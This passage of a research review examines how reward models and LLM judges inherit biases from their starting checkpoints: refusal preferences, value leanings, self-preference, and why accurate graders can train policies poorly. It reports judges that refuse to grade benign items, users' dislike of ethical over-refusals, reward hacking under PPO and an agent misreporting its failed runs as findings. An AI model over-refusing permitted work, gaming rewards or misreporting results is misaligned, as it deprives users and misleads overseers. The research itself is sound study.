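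GPT-4o wrote five responses to each question. It declined without giving a reason (direct refusal), declined with a reason (explained refusal), offered related information instead (redirection), discussed the topic in general terms without giving usable details or admitting that it was withholding anything (partial compliance), and answered the question (full compliance). The table shows how much each kind of refusal's average rating differed from that of full compliance, on seven-point scales.

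| Answer | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −1.42 | −0.62 | +1.11 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | −3.08 | −1.45 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.79 | −1.71 | +2.27 |
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −3.68 | −2.36 | +2.85 |

Partial compliance lowered satisfaction by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. The type of answer explained 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, compared with 0.04% for the motive assigned to participants. Participants preferred full compliance even when their assigned motive was malicious.

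These ratings measure how people feel about an answer, and are a poor guide to whether the chatbot should have refused. Participants were also playing a role, and Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that they kept to it. A later user study, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), found that people were less satisfied with refusals than with hallucinated (made-up) answers. Explanations helped in this study too, raising average satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91.

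### How reward models rank the same answers

Zheng and colleagues then gave the same five types of answer to five public reward models and to GPT-4o as a judge. Two of the reward models came from Skywork, two from the QRM series, and one from the Allen Institute's Tülu 2.5 project. The test covered 45 ambiguous questions like those in the user study and 440 requests from CASE-Bench, a set of requests that look harmful but can be harmless in context. Each grader saw every request with no motive, with a benign motive, and with a malicious motive.

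On the ambiguous questions, most graders ranked full and partial compliance higher when the user's motive was benign, and direct and explained refusals higher when it was malicious. Their rankings evidently depended on the motive, at least when the prompt stated it outright, rather than on a general preference for refusals.

The graders' rankings differed more on CASE-Bench. The Tülu grader and the larger QRM grader ranked full compliance first regardless of motive, while the others ranked it lower. The larger QRM and Skywork graders differed on this even though both are Gemma 2 27B models.

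Graders often rated partial compliance lowest among the ways of refusing, although users liked it most. Several graders rated direct refusals highest when the motive was malicious. Zheng and colleagues think these ratings partly explain why assistants seldom use partial compliance. In their tests of nine assistants, it was the least common way of refusing malicious requests.

Refusal training may not be the reason graders gave partial compliance low scores. Zheng and colleagues' instructions asked for partial answers that were deliberately vague or incomplete, and reward models learn from comparisons in which thorough answers usually win. A grader could therefore mark down such an answer for being vague, regardless of how it scores refusals. Testing vague answers to plainly harmless questions would show how much of the effect comes from vagueness alone.

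### Language-model judges and ethical refusals

Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, compared users' votes on Chatbot Arena with verdicts from two generative judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Both judges rated ethical refusals, which cite safety or moral concerns, more favourably than users did, but they showed no such difference for technical refusals, which cite a limitation of the system. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that most models justify their refusals on ethical grounds.

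Users strongly dislike these refusals. Pasch analyzed about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes and found that ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, compared with a usual rate of 36% (cited in Kireyev's *RAW*, 2026). Requests that provoke refusals differ from other requests, which could account for some of the gap. To reduce this problem, Kireyev compared nearly identical requests that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other 6 showed no clear effect.

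The judges' leniency may not come from their own refusal training, because the voters had been refused something they asked for, whereas the judges were rating replies to other people's requests. People reading someone else's conversation might also be more forgiving of refusals. Both judges had already been trained as assistants, so the comparison cannot show how a base model would have rated the refusals.

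Whatever its cause, a judge's leniency toward ethical refusals can pass to a reward model through the labels. GPT-4o labelled the Tülu comparisons, so a reward model trained on them could learn to favour ethical refusals even if it started from a base model. Reward models trained on the Tülu comparisons had lower Safety scores than those trained on Skywork's, so there is no sign of a strong effect.

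### Judges that decline to grade

A scalar reward model always produces a score, but a generative judge can refuse to grade. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which presents a Brazilian Portuguese model, used Claude to grade answers on a translated benchmark. Claude declined to score two of the six safety items, whatever the answer was, so the safety average silently covered only four items for every model tested.

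Gaps like this can greatly change a result. If an assistant deserves 2 out of 10 on the two missing items and 8 on the other four, its true average is 6, but the reported average is 8. The Manacá team now reports the number of scored items in each category and recommends that others record how often the judge refuses.

Some judges refuse much more often than others. According to Lantern, a research digest, Lipphardt et al. (2026) tried to use Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge which of several answers were more heavily moderated, but it blocked every attempt on safety grounds. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed the same task without refusing. *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on safety in African languages, also found that the cautious design of many models can make them less suitable as judges, particularly in languages with little training data. When OpenAI's content filter rejected a request to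 label an answer, Kireyev used an open model trained for safety classification instead, and together the two labellers covered about 99% of conversations.

These reports seldom distinguish refusals learned in training from those caused by filters that a company runs around its model. The difference matters to a developer choosing a starting checkpoint, because downloaded weights keep the effects of refusal training but don't include the company's filters. A base model has had no refusal training. Anthropic used one as the judge in the main version of *Constitutional AI*.

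When a judge refuses to grade some comparisons, the reward model could also depend more on its starting checkpoint. If the judge skips the most harmful requests, the dataset will contain few of them, and reward training will do little to change how the checkpoint treats such requests.

A judge could also fail more subtly by grading the topic instead of the answer, for example by giving a low score to a careful answer about a disturbing subject. No published study appears to document this directly, though Claude's refusals in the Manacá test come close, since they depended on the item and not on the answer. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the opposite error. A model was asked in Telugu how to run a deepfake advertisement without the featured person's permission. It gave step-by-step instructions and added a short section on ethics, and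 the judge accepted the answer because of that section. This is only one case, but it suggests that a judge can miss harmful content in an answer that looks responsible.

### Separating refusal training from everything else

None of this evidence isolates the effect of refusal training. The checkpoint comparisons never included it as a separate stage. Zheng et al. and Pasch tested finished graders, which differ in both their training data and their starting checkpoints.

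An experiment could isolate it by tuning two copies of one base model on the same instructions, with refusals of harmful requests included for only one of them. The other would get the same number of ordinary examples instead, so that both had equally long training. A third copy could learn to refuse harmless requests too. The team would then train a reward model from each copy on the same comparisons and measure

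g = r(refusal) − r(compliant answer)

separately for harmful and harmless requests, after putting each grader's scores on a common scale.

The average of the two values of g measures the grader's general preference for refusals, and the value for harmful requests minus the value for harmless ones measures how well the grader separates the two kinds of request. Suppose that without refusal training g is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. If refusal training changes these values to 2 and 0, it has only increased the grader's general preference for refusals. If it changes them to 2 and −2, the grader separates the requests better, and its general preference for refusals is unchanged.

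The team should run the experiment twice, once with comparisons that include refusals and once without them. In the second run, any difference between the graders would have to come from the starting checkpoints. If adding a few thousand refusal comparisons made the difference disappear, a developer could correct an unwanted bias toward refusals with better data rather than by switching checkpoints.

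## Values and family preferences that survive reward training

A reward model can also inherit preferences from its starting checkpoint that no tuning stage was meant to teach. Researchers have found two kinds in finished reward models, a leaning towards certain values and a slight preference for text from the reward model's own model family. The leaning towards certain values seems to begin in pretraining, while the family preference probably comes partly from tuning.

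### One-word answers from ten reward models

The research on values began with exhaustive token search. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 tokens for a Llama 3 model and 256,000 for a Gemma 2 model. Longer answers would have made a complete search impractical, because each extra token multiplies the number of candidates.

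The study covered ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. One developer had trained a Gemma reward model and a Llama reward model on the same comparisons. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the Llama model favored variants of "Freedom". Model family explained 27% of the variance in how much the ten models' rankings differed from one another.

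Christian and colleagues used word lists compiled and validated by psychologists for the follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. One list covers agency, meaning individual goals ("success", "capability"), and communion, meaning relationships ("love", "friends"). Another covers five moral concerns: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The same ten reward models scored the listed words, instead of the whole vocabulary, as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

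When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama graders ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma graders did. The group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), so the groups overlapped a great deal. If both followed bell curves of equal width, a random Llama ranking of agency words would be higher than a random Gemma one about 61% of the time.

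Among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the shared vocabulary, Llama graders had more agency words than Gemma graders did, but they still had more communion words than agency words. Llama graders averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while Gemma graders averaged five communion words and no agency words.

The prompts about the worst thing test whether graders simply score certain words highly whatever the question. On these prompts, the order of the two families reversed for agency and communion, with Llama graders ranking communion words higher than Gemma graders did and Gemma graders ranking agency words higher. The order also reversed for words about care. But for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked them higher for both the best and the worst thing, so those three differences may reflect a preference for the words more than for the values.

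### The split is older than instruction tuning

Developers often build reward models on finished assistants, so someone who audited only the reward models could easily have attributed the models' values to Meta's and Google's assistant tuning. To check this, Christian and colleagues compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, measuring the probability that each version gave to 82 agency and communion nouns after the same prompts.

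The split appeared in both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions, and it reversed in both when the prompts asked for the worst thing, so the bias did not begin with instruction tuning. Tuning may still have strengthened it. The test statistic for the reversal was 58.3 in the tuned models and 43.2 in the pretrained ones, but this statistic measures how clearly an effect stands out from the noise and is only an indirect guide to its size.

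Starting from the Llama base model instead of a Llama assistant would probably not reduce this bias. Switching to another model family would replace it with a different one.

The team traced the split through the probabilities of language models, but every reward model it trained started from an instruction-tuned checkpoint. A new reward head doesn't simply read out those probabilities, so it is still an inference that a reward model built directly on pretrained Llama would lean towards agency. Training one reward model from each pretrained model would test this.

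The difference between the assistants also appears in larger models. Christian and colleagues compared them using the weighted implicit reward described earlier, which shows what would have to be rewarded to turn one model into the other. They paired every Llama 3 assistant from 1 to 70 billion parameters with every Gemma 2 assistant from 2 to 27 billion. In all 21 pairs, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in the direction from Gemma to Llama, and "Love" was among the two lowest-scoring tokens.

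The gap also grew with model size. With Llama 3.2 3B held fixed, the distance between the two words was 0.89 for the smallest Gemma model, 1.45 for the middle one and 1.94 for the largest. This may reflect greater confidence rather than stronger values. If a larger model puts more probability on its first choice, every other word gets less, and the measure rises even though the order of the words is the same.

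### How much reward training removes

Christian and colleagues tested whether preference data erases the split by training their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They trained five pairs, each with one Llama and one Gemma model, using the same data, settings and Bradley–Terry loss within each pair. One pair learned from about 77,000 Skywork comparisons, and the other four learned from 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 Unified Feedback comparisons. Each model went through its data twice, and the team saved a copy every 1,000 steps and searched each copy's full vocabulary.

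With the Skywork data, the gap between the Gemma and Llama reward models was widest at the first checkpoint. The two then moved closer together. The Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision". They stopped converging about a third of the way through training, before the gap had closed.

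| Graders compared | Comparisons | Gap at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Still open |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely faded |
| Qwen and Llama | Up to 106,000 | Still open |
| Public Llama and Gemma graders with a regularizer | More than 630,000 | Large |

The number of comparisons mattered, but their source made little difference. The team estimates that overcoming the Llama–Gemma gap takes roughly 100,000 comparisons. Some well-known open recipes use fewer, such as Skywork with 80,000 and *HelpSteer2* with 10,000 rated pairs.

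The estimate is specific to these two families. In an exploratory run, the team added a reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which favoured communion even more than Gemma's did. The gap between it and the others did not shrink during training on the Skywork data and may have grown. The gap also remained after training on 106,000 comparisons from the other collection.

### Why the gap can outlast the data

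The most likely reason these preferences survive reward training is that few of the training comparisons bear on them. Preference datasets consist mostly of requests for help, explanations and code, and two answers to such a request rarely differ in whether they favour freedom or love. In the toy model from the section on sequential training, the starting weights keep their influence wherever relevant comparisons are scarce, even if the dataset is large.

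The timing in the Skywork run fits this explanation. After 4,000 steps, when the graders were still on their first pass through the data, about 88% of token pairs in the Llama grader's ranking were already in their final order, as were about 93% in the Gemma and Qwen graders' rankings. The comparisons that followed were new to the graders but changed the values little.

The training method may also have preserved the old values. The experiment used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Training all the weights might remove the gap with less data, but the experiment didn't test this. It also didn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training. Two passes take about 1,600 steps with 13,000 comparisons and about 13,000 steps with 106,000, so the larger dataset also gave the graders eight times as many steps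 to move away from their starting points.

Qwen's result is harder to explain as an initial preference that fades during training. If training only weakened the preferences the checkpoint started with, the gap should have been widest at the beginning. A gap that holds steady or grows suggests that the same comparisons can push different checkpoints in different directions, perhaps because each represents the difference between good and bad answers differently. More data of the same kind might not correct that.

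The developers of the public graders trained on more than 630,000 comparisons used a regularizer, the remedy for feature distortion described earlier, which may also have protected the old values. They then trained the graders further on the Skywork comparisons with the ordinary loss, and a striking gap still remained. But the data and settings for these graders also differ from those Christian and colleagues used. Training two graders on the same comparisons, one with the regularizer and one without, would show how much the regularizer contributes to the gap.

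Christian and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Murthy and others (2026), who tracked how assistants trade off values during RLHF. Murthy and others also found that the choice of base model had a lasting effect. The differences narrowed during training but did not disappear.

### What one-word answers leave out

The 54 prompts are rewordings of only two questions, one about the best thing and one about the worst. The team produced 27 wordings of each by combining three adjectives, three endings ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and three ways of asking for a single word. The results are therefore robust to phrasing, but they do not show how the graders would treat a dilemma about, say, a career and a sick parent.

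Reward models also train mostly on answers of many sentences, so a one-word reply is unusual input. A leaning that shows up in one-word replies could disappear among the many other features of a long answer. The 2025 study by Christian, Kirk and colleagues offers some evidence against this. They used an optimisation method from jailbreak research to search for high-scoring answers of several tokens, and found the same general patterns. But the strings that a reward model scores highest are weak evidence of how it scores ordinary answers.

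The question "What is the greatest thing ever?" also has no correct answer. When two graders disagree, at least one must depart from any given standard, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Finding out would require human judgments of the same words. The 2025 study used judgments from EloEverything, a website where volunteers compare concepts, people and things, but its raters are hardly representative of humanity.

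Some values may come at least partly from reward training. The 2025 study also found that reward models systematically gave low scores to references to identity groups, including Black, Jewish and gay people. The study tentatively suggests that comparisons meant to teach harmlessness contain many such references in hateful text, so reward models learn to penalise the words themselves. Checking the pretrained versions, as the later study did for agency and communion, would show whether the low scores predate that training.

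### A preference for the family's own text

While building RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour text from the model they started from. They collected eight language models' answers to 977 prompts and scored them all with their own reward models, which were built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen checkpoints. They then converted each reward model's scores into ranks for each prompt and averaged the ranks.

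The test compares how graders from different model families rank the same answers, because a high rank from one family's graders could just mean that the answers are better. For example, if Llama graders rank a Qwen assistant's answers third on average and Qwen graders rank them second, the difference comes from the graders, since the answers are the same.

Each group ranked text from its own family higher than the other groups did. Malik and colleagues call this preference slight but statistically significant. It depended partly on the training data. Graders trained on the Tülu comparisons favoured Tülu's text more than those trained on Skywork's, which is unsurprising because the Tülu comparisons include answers written by Tülu SFT. But the preference for the family's own text remained when the team separated the graders by training data.

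Tülu 3 and Llama Instruct descend from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 models, yet graders built on Tülu ranked Tülu's text higher than graders built on Llama did, and the reverse held for Llama's text. Shared pretraining cannot explain this difference, so something in the later tuning must have caused it, and reward training did not remove it. Christian and colleagues found the opposite for agency and communion.

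Each assistant's tuning favoured certain habits, such as a particular length, layout or tone. A grader built on that assistant may score text with those habits higher without recognising who wrote it. Malik and colleagues also trained graders from the pretrained versions of Llama and Qwen. If those graders showed less preference for the corresponding assistant's text, the case against tuning would be stronger.

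A slight family preference does the most damage when a grader compares answers from different models, as in benchmarks and training data selection. Partly for this reason, Malik and colleagues used answers from many models in most parts of RewardBench 2.

### Judges and their own answers

Researchers knew that generative judges tend to favour their own text before anyone tested reward models for a similar bias. A scalar reward model generates no text, so it can only favour the style of related models. The bias is hard to measure, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

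To rule out that explanation, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models. It saw each pair in both orders and counted as choosing its own answer only if it did so both times. The paper subtracted a baseline from this rate, which was how often the same model consistently chose a designated answer when other models had written both.

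Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19%, against a baseline of 42%. More capable models were not reliably less biased. Asking the biased judges to compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

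A result near zero doesn't always mean a judge is fair. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct chose its own answer in 0.7% of pairs and the designated answer in 0.7% of the others, which means it almost never gave the same verdict when the order of the answers changed.

The baseline also removes less of the judge's general preferences, such as for long answers, than the team intended. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so a preference for length raises the rate for some pairs and lowers it for others. If the judge writes long answers, that preference still makes it choose its own answers more often. The measure therefore combines favouritism towards the judge's own text with a preference for the style it learned to write in, and both are relevant to what tuning leaves behind.

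Models in the same family can differ widely. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose its own answers 23 percentage points more often than its baseline, while the earlier DeepSeek-V3-0324, a model of the same size, was only 2 points above its baseline. Later training could explain the difference, but the architecture also changed. The experiment did not compare assistants with their base models, so it cannot show whether tuning makes models favor their own answers.

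The evidence for favouring models from the same family is weaker for judges. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and all of them favoured their own output. Judges built on Qwen also favoured the other Qwen-based model in nine of twelve pairings. If each pairing were an independent coin toss, nine or more would come up about 7% of the time, so this is suggestive at best. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) looked for ways to reduce self-preference on open-ended tasks by changing the style of the answers and the post-training data, both of which tuning determines.

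A judge might also overrate its own work because it cannot detect its flaws. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six leading models on everyday tasks at Epoch AI, a research group. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then treated those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

Newer models still produce flawed work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A model that misses a flaw while doing the work may also miss it while grading, but this is an inference, because the example comes from doing a task rather than judging one.

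A reward model built from the same checkpoint as an assistant could miss the same errors the assistant makes, and would then score those mistakes too highly even if it didn't favor the assistant's style. Malik and colleagues' ranks are consistent with both explanations. To separate them, researchers could take answers with known errors from several model families, have one model rewrite them all in the same style, and measure whether each reward model still misses more of its own family's errors.

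## What changes when the reward model trains another model

In the most direct test so far, Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu model. The three most accurate, all built on Llama Instruct, improved it less than much weaker ones built on Tülu itself. A more accurate reward model from another lineage may therefore be a worse choice for training an assistant, even if one from the assistant's own lineage shares its blind spots.

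### Picking answers and changing the model

In best-of-N selection, the developer keeps only the highest-scoring answer, so only the order of the scores matters. Razin, Wang and colleagues point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that a perfectly accurate grader is always the best choice for this use.

PPO instead makes answers that scored better than expected more likely and those that scored worse less likely, then repeats the cycle with new answers from the model being trained (the policy). Unlike in best-of-N, the size of the score gaps matters, because it determines how much each answer changes the policy. The answers also change during training as the policy learns to produce whatever scores well. If the reward model overrates some rare kind of answer, best-of-N does harm only when such an answer appears among the N, but PPO can make that kind of answer common.

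Reward models that are equally good at picking answers can produce very different results when used to train another model. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared three kinds of reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They did about equally well in best-of-N selection, but when each was used to train a smaller Llama model with PPO, performance quickly fell with two of them because of reward hacking.

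### 113 graders picking among 16 answers

In their best-of-N experiment, Malik and colleagues had Tülu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each question in seven tests, including tests of mathematics, coding and factual recall. For each of 113 reward models, they calculated how Tülu would have scored if it had always given the answer that reward model rated highest. These results had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores. Factuality was the most predictive RewardBench 2 domain, while Focus and Ties were less predictive.

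The team deliberately used a fairly weak model to write the answers. Stronger models answered more of the questions correctly, so choosing among their answers made less difference. The graders also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Among graders of similar accuracy, the benchmark would probably be less predictive.

### 17 graders training one policy

The PPO experiment again used Tülu 3 8B SFT as the policy, with prompts from the Tülu comparisons. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO. Tülu 3 8B DPO, trained on the same comparisons, averaged 60.3.

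| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu start, Tülu comparisons with or without Skywork's | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Llama Instruct start, Tülu comparisons with or without Skywork's | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tülu start, Skywork comparisons only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Tülu start, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

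Among the nine graders in the first row, accuracy made almost no difference. The policy scored 60.2 with the least accurate of the nine and 59.8 with the most accurate, both close to the DPO model's score. Accuracy mattered only at the low end, where the worst grader lowered the policy's score to 38.0.

The Llama Instruct graders raised the policy's average by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. One of the deliberately bad graders, with a RewardBench 2 score of 41.4, matched the best of them. Yet the Llama Instruct graders were the best of all 17 at picking among Tülu's answers, so they could evidently distinguish good answers from bad ones, at least before training changed the policy.

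The gap remains when the reward models share the same training data and settings. Three of them were trained on both preference datasets for one epoch at the same learning rate. The policy scored 60.4 with the reward model that started from Tülu SFT, and 54.5 and 55.8 with the two that started from Llama Instruct. When reward models were trained on the Tülu preference data alone, again with matching settings, the policy scored 59.5 and 60.3 with the two that started from Tülu models and 56.4 with the one that started from Llama Instruct.

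Reward hacking late in training doesn't fully explain the results either, because the team reported the best checkpoint from each grader's runs. An early gain would have counted even if further training had undone it.

The team also repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty for drift, 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the gap remained. Under the RLHF formula given earlier, this is equivalent to multiplying every score by about 1.5. If the Llama graders' scores had been slightly too close together to move the policy, the weaker penalty should have helped. The check doesn't rule out a much larger difference in scale.

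The two graders trained only on Skywork's comparisons did worse than the first nine, although they started from Tülu SFT. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the prompts in the graders' training data and those used for PPO. The answers could also matter, because the Tülu comparisons include answers written by Tülu SFT, which is also the policy. Unlike the Llama graders, these two were also worse than most of the first nine at picking among 16 answers.

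### What the lineage result does and doesn't cover

As with the family preference, any mismatch between Tülu and Llama Instruct must come from tuning after their shared pretraining. The stage of Tülu's tuning from which the reward model started made little difference. Two of the first nine reward models started from the final Tülu checkpoint, and the policies trained with them scored 59.8 and 59.9. The policy scored 60.4 with the reward model that started from the SFT checkpoint and was trained on the same combined data.

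None of the 17 graders started from a base model, so the experiment can't show whether starting from an instruction-tuned checkpoint makes a grader more or less useful for reinforcement learning. It also left out Qwen, because PPO is harder to set up when the grader and the policy use different tokenizers.

More seriously, Malik and colleagues used only one policy, so their results can't show whether the Llama graders did badly because their lineage differed from the policy's or because they are poor graders for reinforcement learning in general. Using the same graders to train a Llama Instruct policy would help distinguish these explanations.

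### Why an accurate grader can train a model slowly

Razin and colleagues offer a theory of how a reward model could be accurate but bad for training. It concerns reward variance, which is how widely the reward model's scores vary across the answers a policy is likely to write.

Suppose a policy has two possible answers to a request. It gives the better one, A, with probability p and the worse one, B, otherwise. Training adjusts the gap between the policy's raw scores for the two answers, and the push on that gap is

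p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B)

where r_A and r_B are the rewards. The reward variance is the same expression with the last bracket squared. Let p be 50%. A grader that scores the answers 1 and 0 gives a push of 0.25, while one that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 gives a push of 0.005. Both rank the answers perfectly, but the policy initially learns 50 times more slowly from the second.

Multiplying the second grader's scores by 50 would solve the problem here, and the team put all graders on a common scale in its experiments. Rescaling doesn't help if most of a grader's range is used on answers the policy rarely writes, such as when it gives gibberish −1 and every sensible answer about 0.5.

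The main theorem gives a minimum time for the average reward to rise by a set amount. This minimum grows with the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum ten times as long. The limit applies to the true quality of the answers as well as to the reward model's scores.

Another theorem shows that the best grader depends on the policy. Suppose answers A and C are both excellent, but one grader gives a high score only to A and another only to C. A policy that sometimes writes A but almost never C will learn quickly from the first grader and hardly at all from the second. The second grader is better for a policy that sometimes writes C but almost never A. The proof assumes that each answer has its own adjustable number, whereas in a real language model, learning one answer also changes the probability of similar ones.

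To test the theory, the team trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with several graders. A stronger reward model stood in for human judgment. The team made one grader by compressing that model's scores without changing their order, which kept its accuracy perfect but left a variance of only 0.11. Five ordinary graders had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and ranked the policy's own answers correctly 59% to 66% of the time. The policy improved significantly more slowly with the perfectly accurate grader than with less accurate ones.

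After one pass through the prompts, true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Its correlation with the average of the two was 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of graders, one of them artificial, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy does harm. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where gains from inaccurate graders levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

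*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) adds a case in which a wrong score speeds up learning. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer 5% of the time, a mediocre one 50% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is 0. In the paper's simplest model, the push on each answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The excellent answer gets a push of 0.05 and the mediocre one 0.40, so the policy soon writes the mediocre answer almost every time and gets stuck. If the grader wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.9, the push on the excellent answer rises to 0.095, and the push on the mediocre one becomes negative.

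### Could low variance explain the lineage effect?

A grader built on Llama Instruct might rank Tülu's answers correctly but give them nearly equal scores. It would then be excellent at picking answers but poor for training, and the policy would end up close to where it started, which is what happened. The Llama Instruct graders' high Ties scores are weak evidence for this, since Ties rewards giving similar scores to equally good answers.

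But the theorem only shows that such mismatches can exist, not that a grader from another lineage will have low variance on a policy's answers. Reward hacking could also produce the result if the policy learned habits that the Llama graders score highly, such as the style of Llama models, but that didn't help on the nine tests.

The reward models' scores during PPO would help separate the two explanations. The scores should barely rise if low variance is the cause, but climb while the test results stay flat if reward hacking is the cause.

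### Tests with other policies

No one appears to have repeated the Tülu experiment exactly, but two projects allow a rough check because they trained several policies with public reward models. Shang and colleagues used 13 reward models to train four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with RLOO, a relative of PPO that needs less compute. The reward models' accuracy on the training prompts had a correlation below 0.4 with the policies' improvement, and their accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with it.

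A reward model's effect can depend heavily on the policy it trains. A 1.8-billion-parameter reward model from the InternLM family correctly ranked 82.8% of pairs from the training prompts. Of the 13 reward models, it improved OLMo-2-1B-SFT the most. But when it trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the trained model beat the original in only 0.9% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. The reward model was unrelated to either policy, so shared lineage can't explain the difference.

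The next table shows the same kind of win rate for three other graders, each with 8 billion parameters. Two are Skywork graders trained on the same comparisons, and the third is one of the Llama Instruct graders from the RewardBench 2 project.

| Policy | Skywork, Llama start | Skywork, Qwen start | RewardBench 2, Llama start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 67.7% | 70.2% | 71.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 69.5% | 71.6% | 70.1% |
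| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 61.0% | 58.6% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 95.7% | 96.5% | 96.3% |

The Qwen start was slightly ahead of the Llama start for both the Llama policies and the Qwen policy. If starting from the policy's own model family generally helped, the Llama start should have been ahead for the Llama policies. Each figure comes from one training run and 500 prompts, so differences of two or three points could easily be chance.

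The RewardBench 2 grader improved every policy, including the two from outside the Llama family. But as measured by another reward model, its gain was the smallest of all 13 graders in OLMo and the second smallest in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where only the InternLM grader did worse. This is some evidence that it is a weak grader for training in general, and that its poor results with Tülu had less to do with lineage.

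These runs don't refute the Tülu result. They used smaller policies and measured how highly a judge rated the answers, rather than performance on tests such as mathematics. The team also rescaled the rewards in every batch to the same spread. If the Llama graders failed with Tülu because their scores were too close together, this rescaling could have removed the problem.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to the original experiment in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* by using PPO and measuring performance on 20 benchmarks. Their reward models included one from Skywork, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and InternLM2-7B-Reward, which started from an InternLM2 SFT checkpoint according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026).

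| Policy | Score before PPO | Change with Skywork's Llama grader | Change with the InternLM2 grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.4 | +1.9 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 55.0 | +2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64.5 | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 56.5 | +1.4 | +1.3 |

The Skywork reward model helped the checkpoint it was built from no more than it helped the smaller Qwen model. The InternLM2 reward model helped the InternLM policy most, and a 20-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. Only the InternLM results, then, suggest that a reward model helps policies from its own family more than others.

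### Choosing a checkpoint for reinforcement learning

Dou and colleagues also found that an earlier training stage can make a grader more useful for training without making it much more accurate. They first taught their graders to recognise whether two answers came from the same model, then trained them on human rankings. Graders that skipped the first stage were competitive at predicting preferences. But an InternLM3 policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter grader scored 60.8 when the grader had skipped the first stage, compared with 63.2 when it had gone through both. Studies that compare starting checkpoints only on grader accuracy could miss similar effects, good or bad, from instruction tuning or preference tuning.

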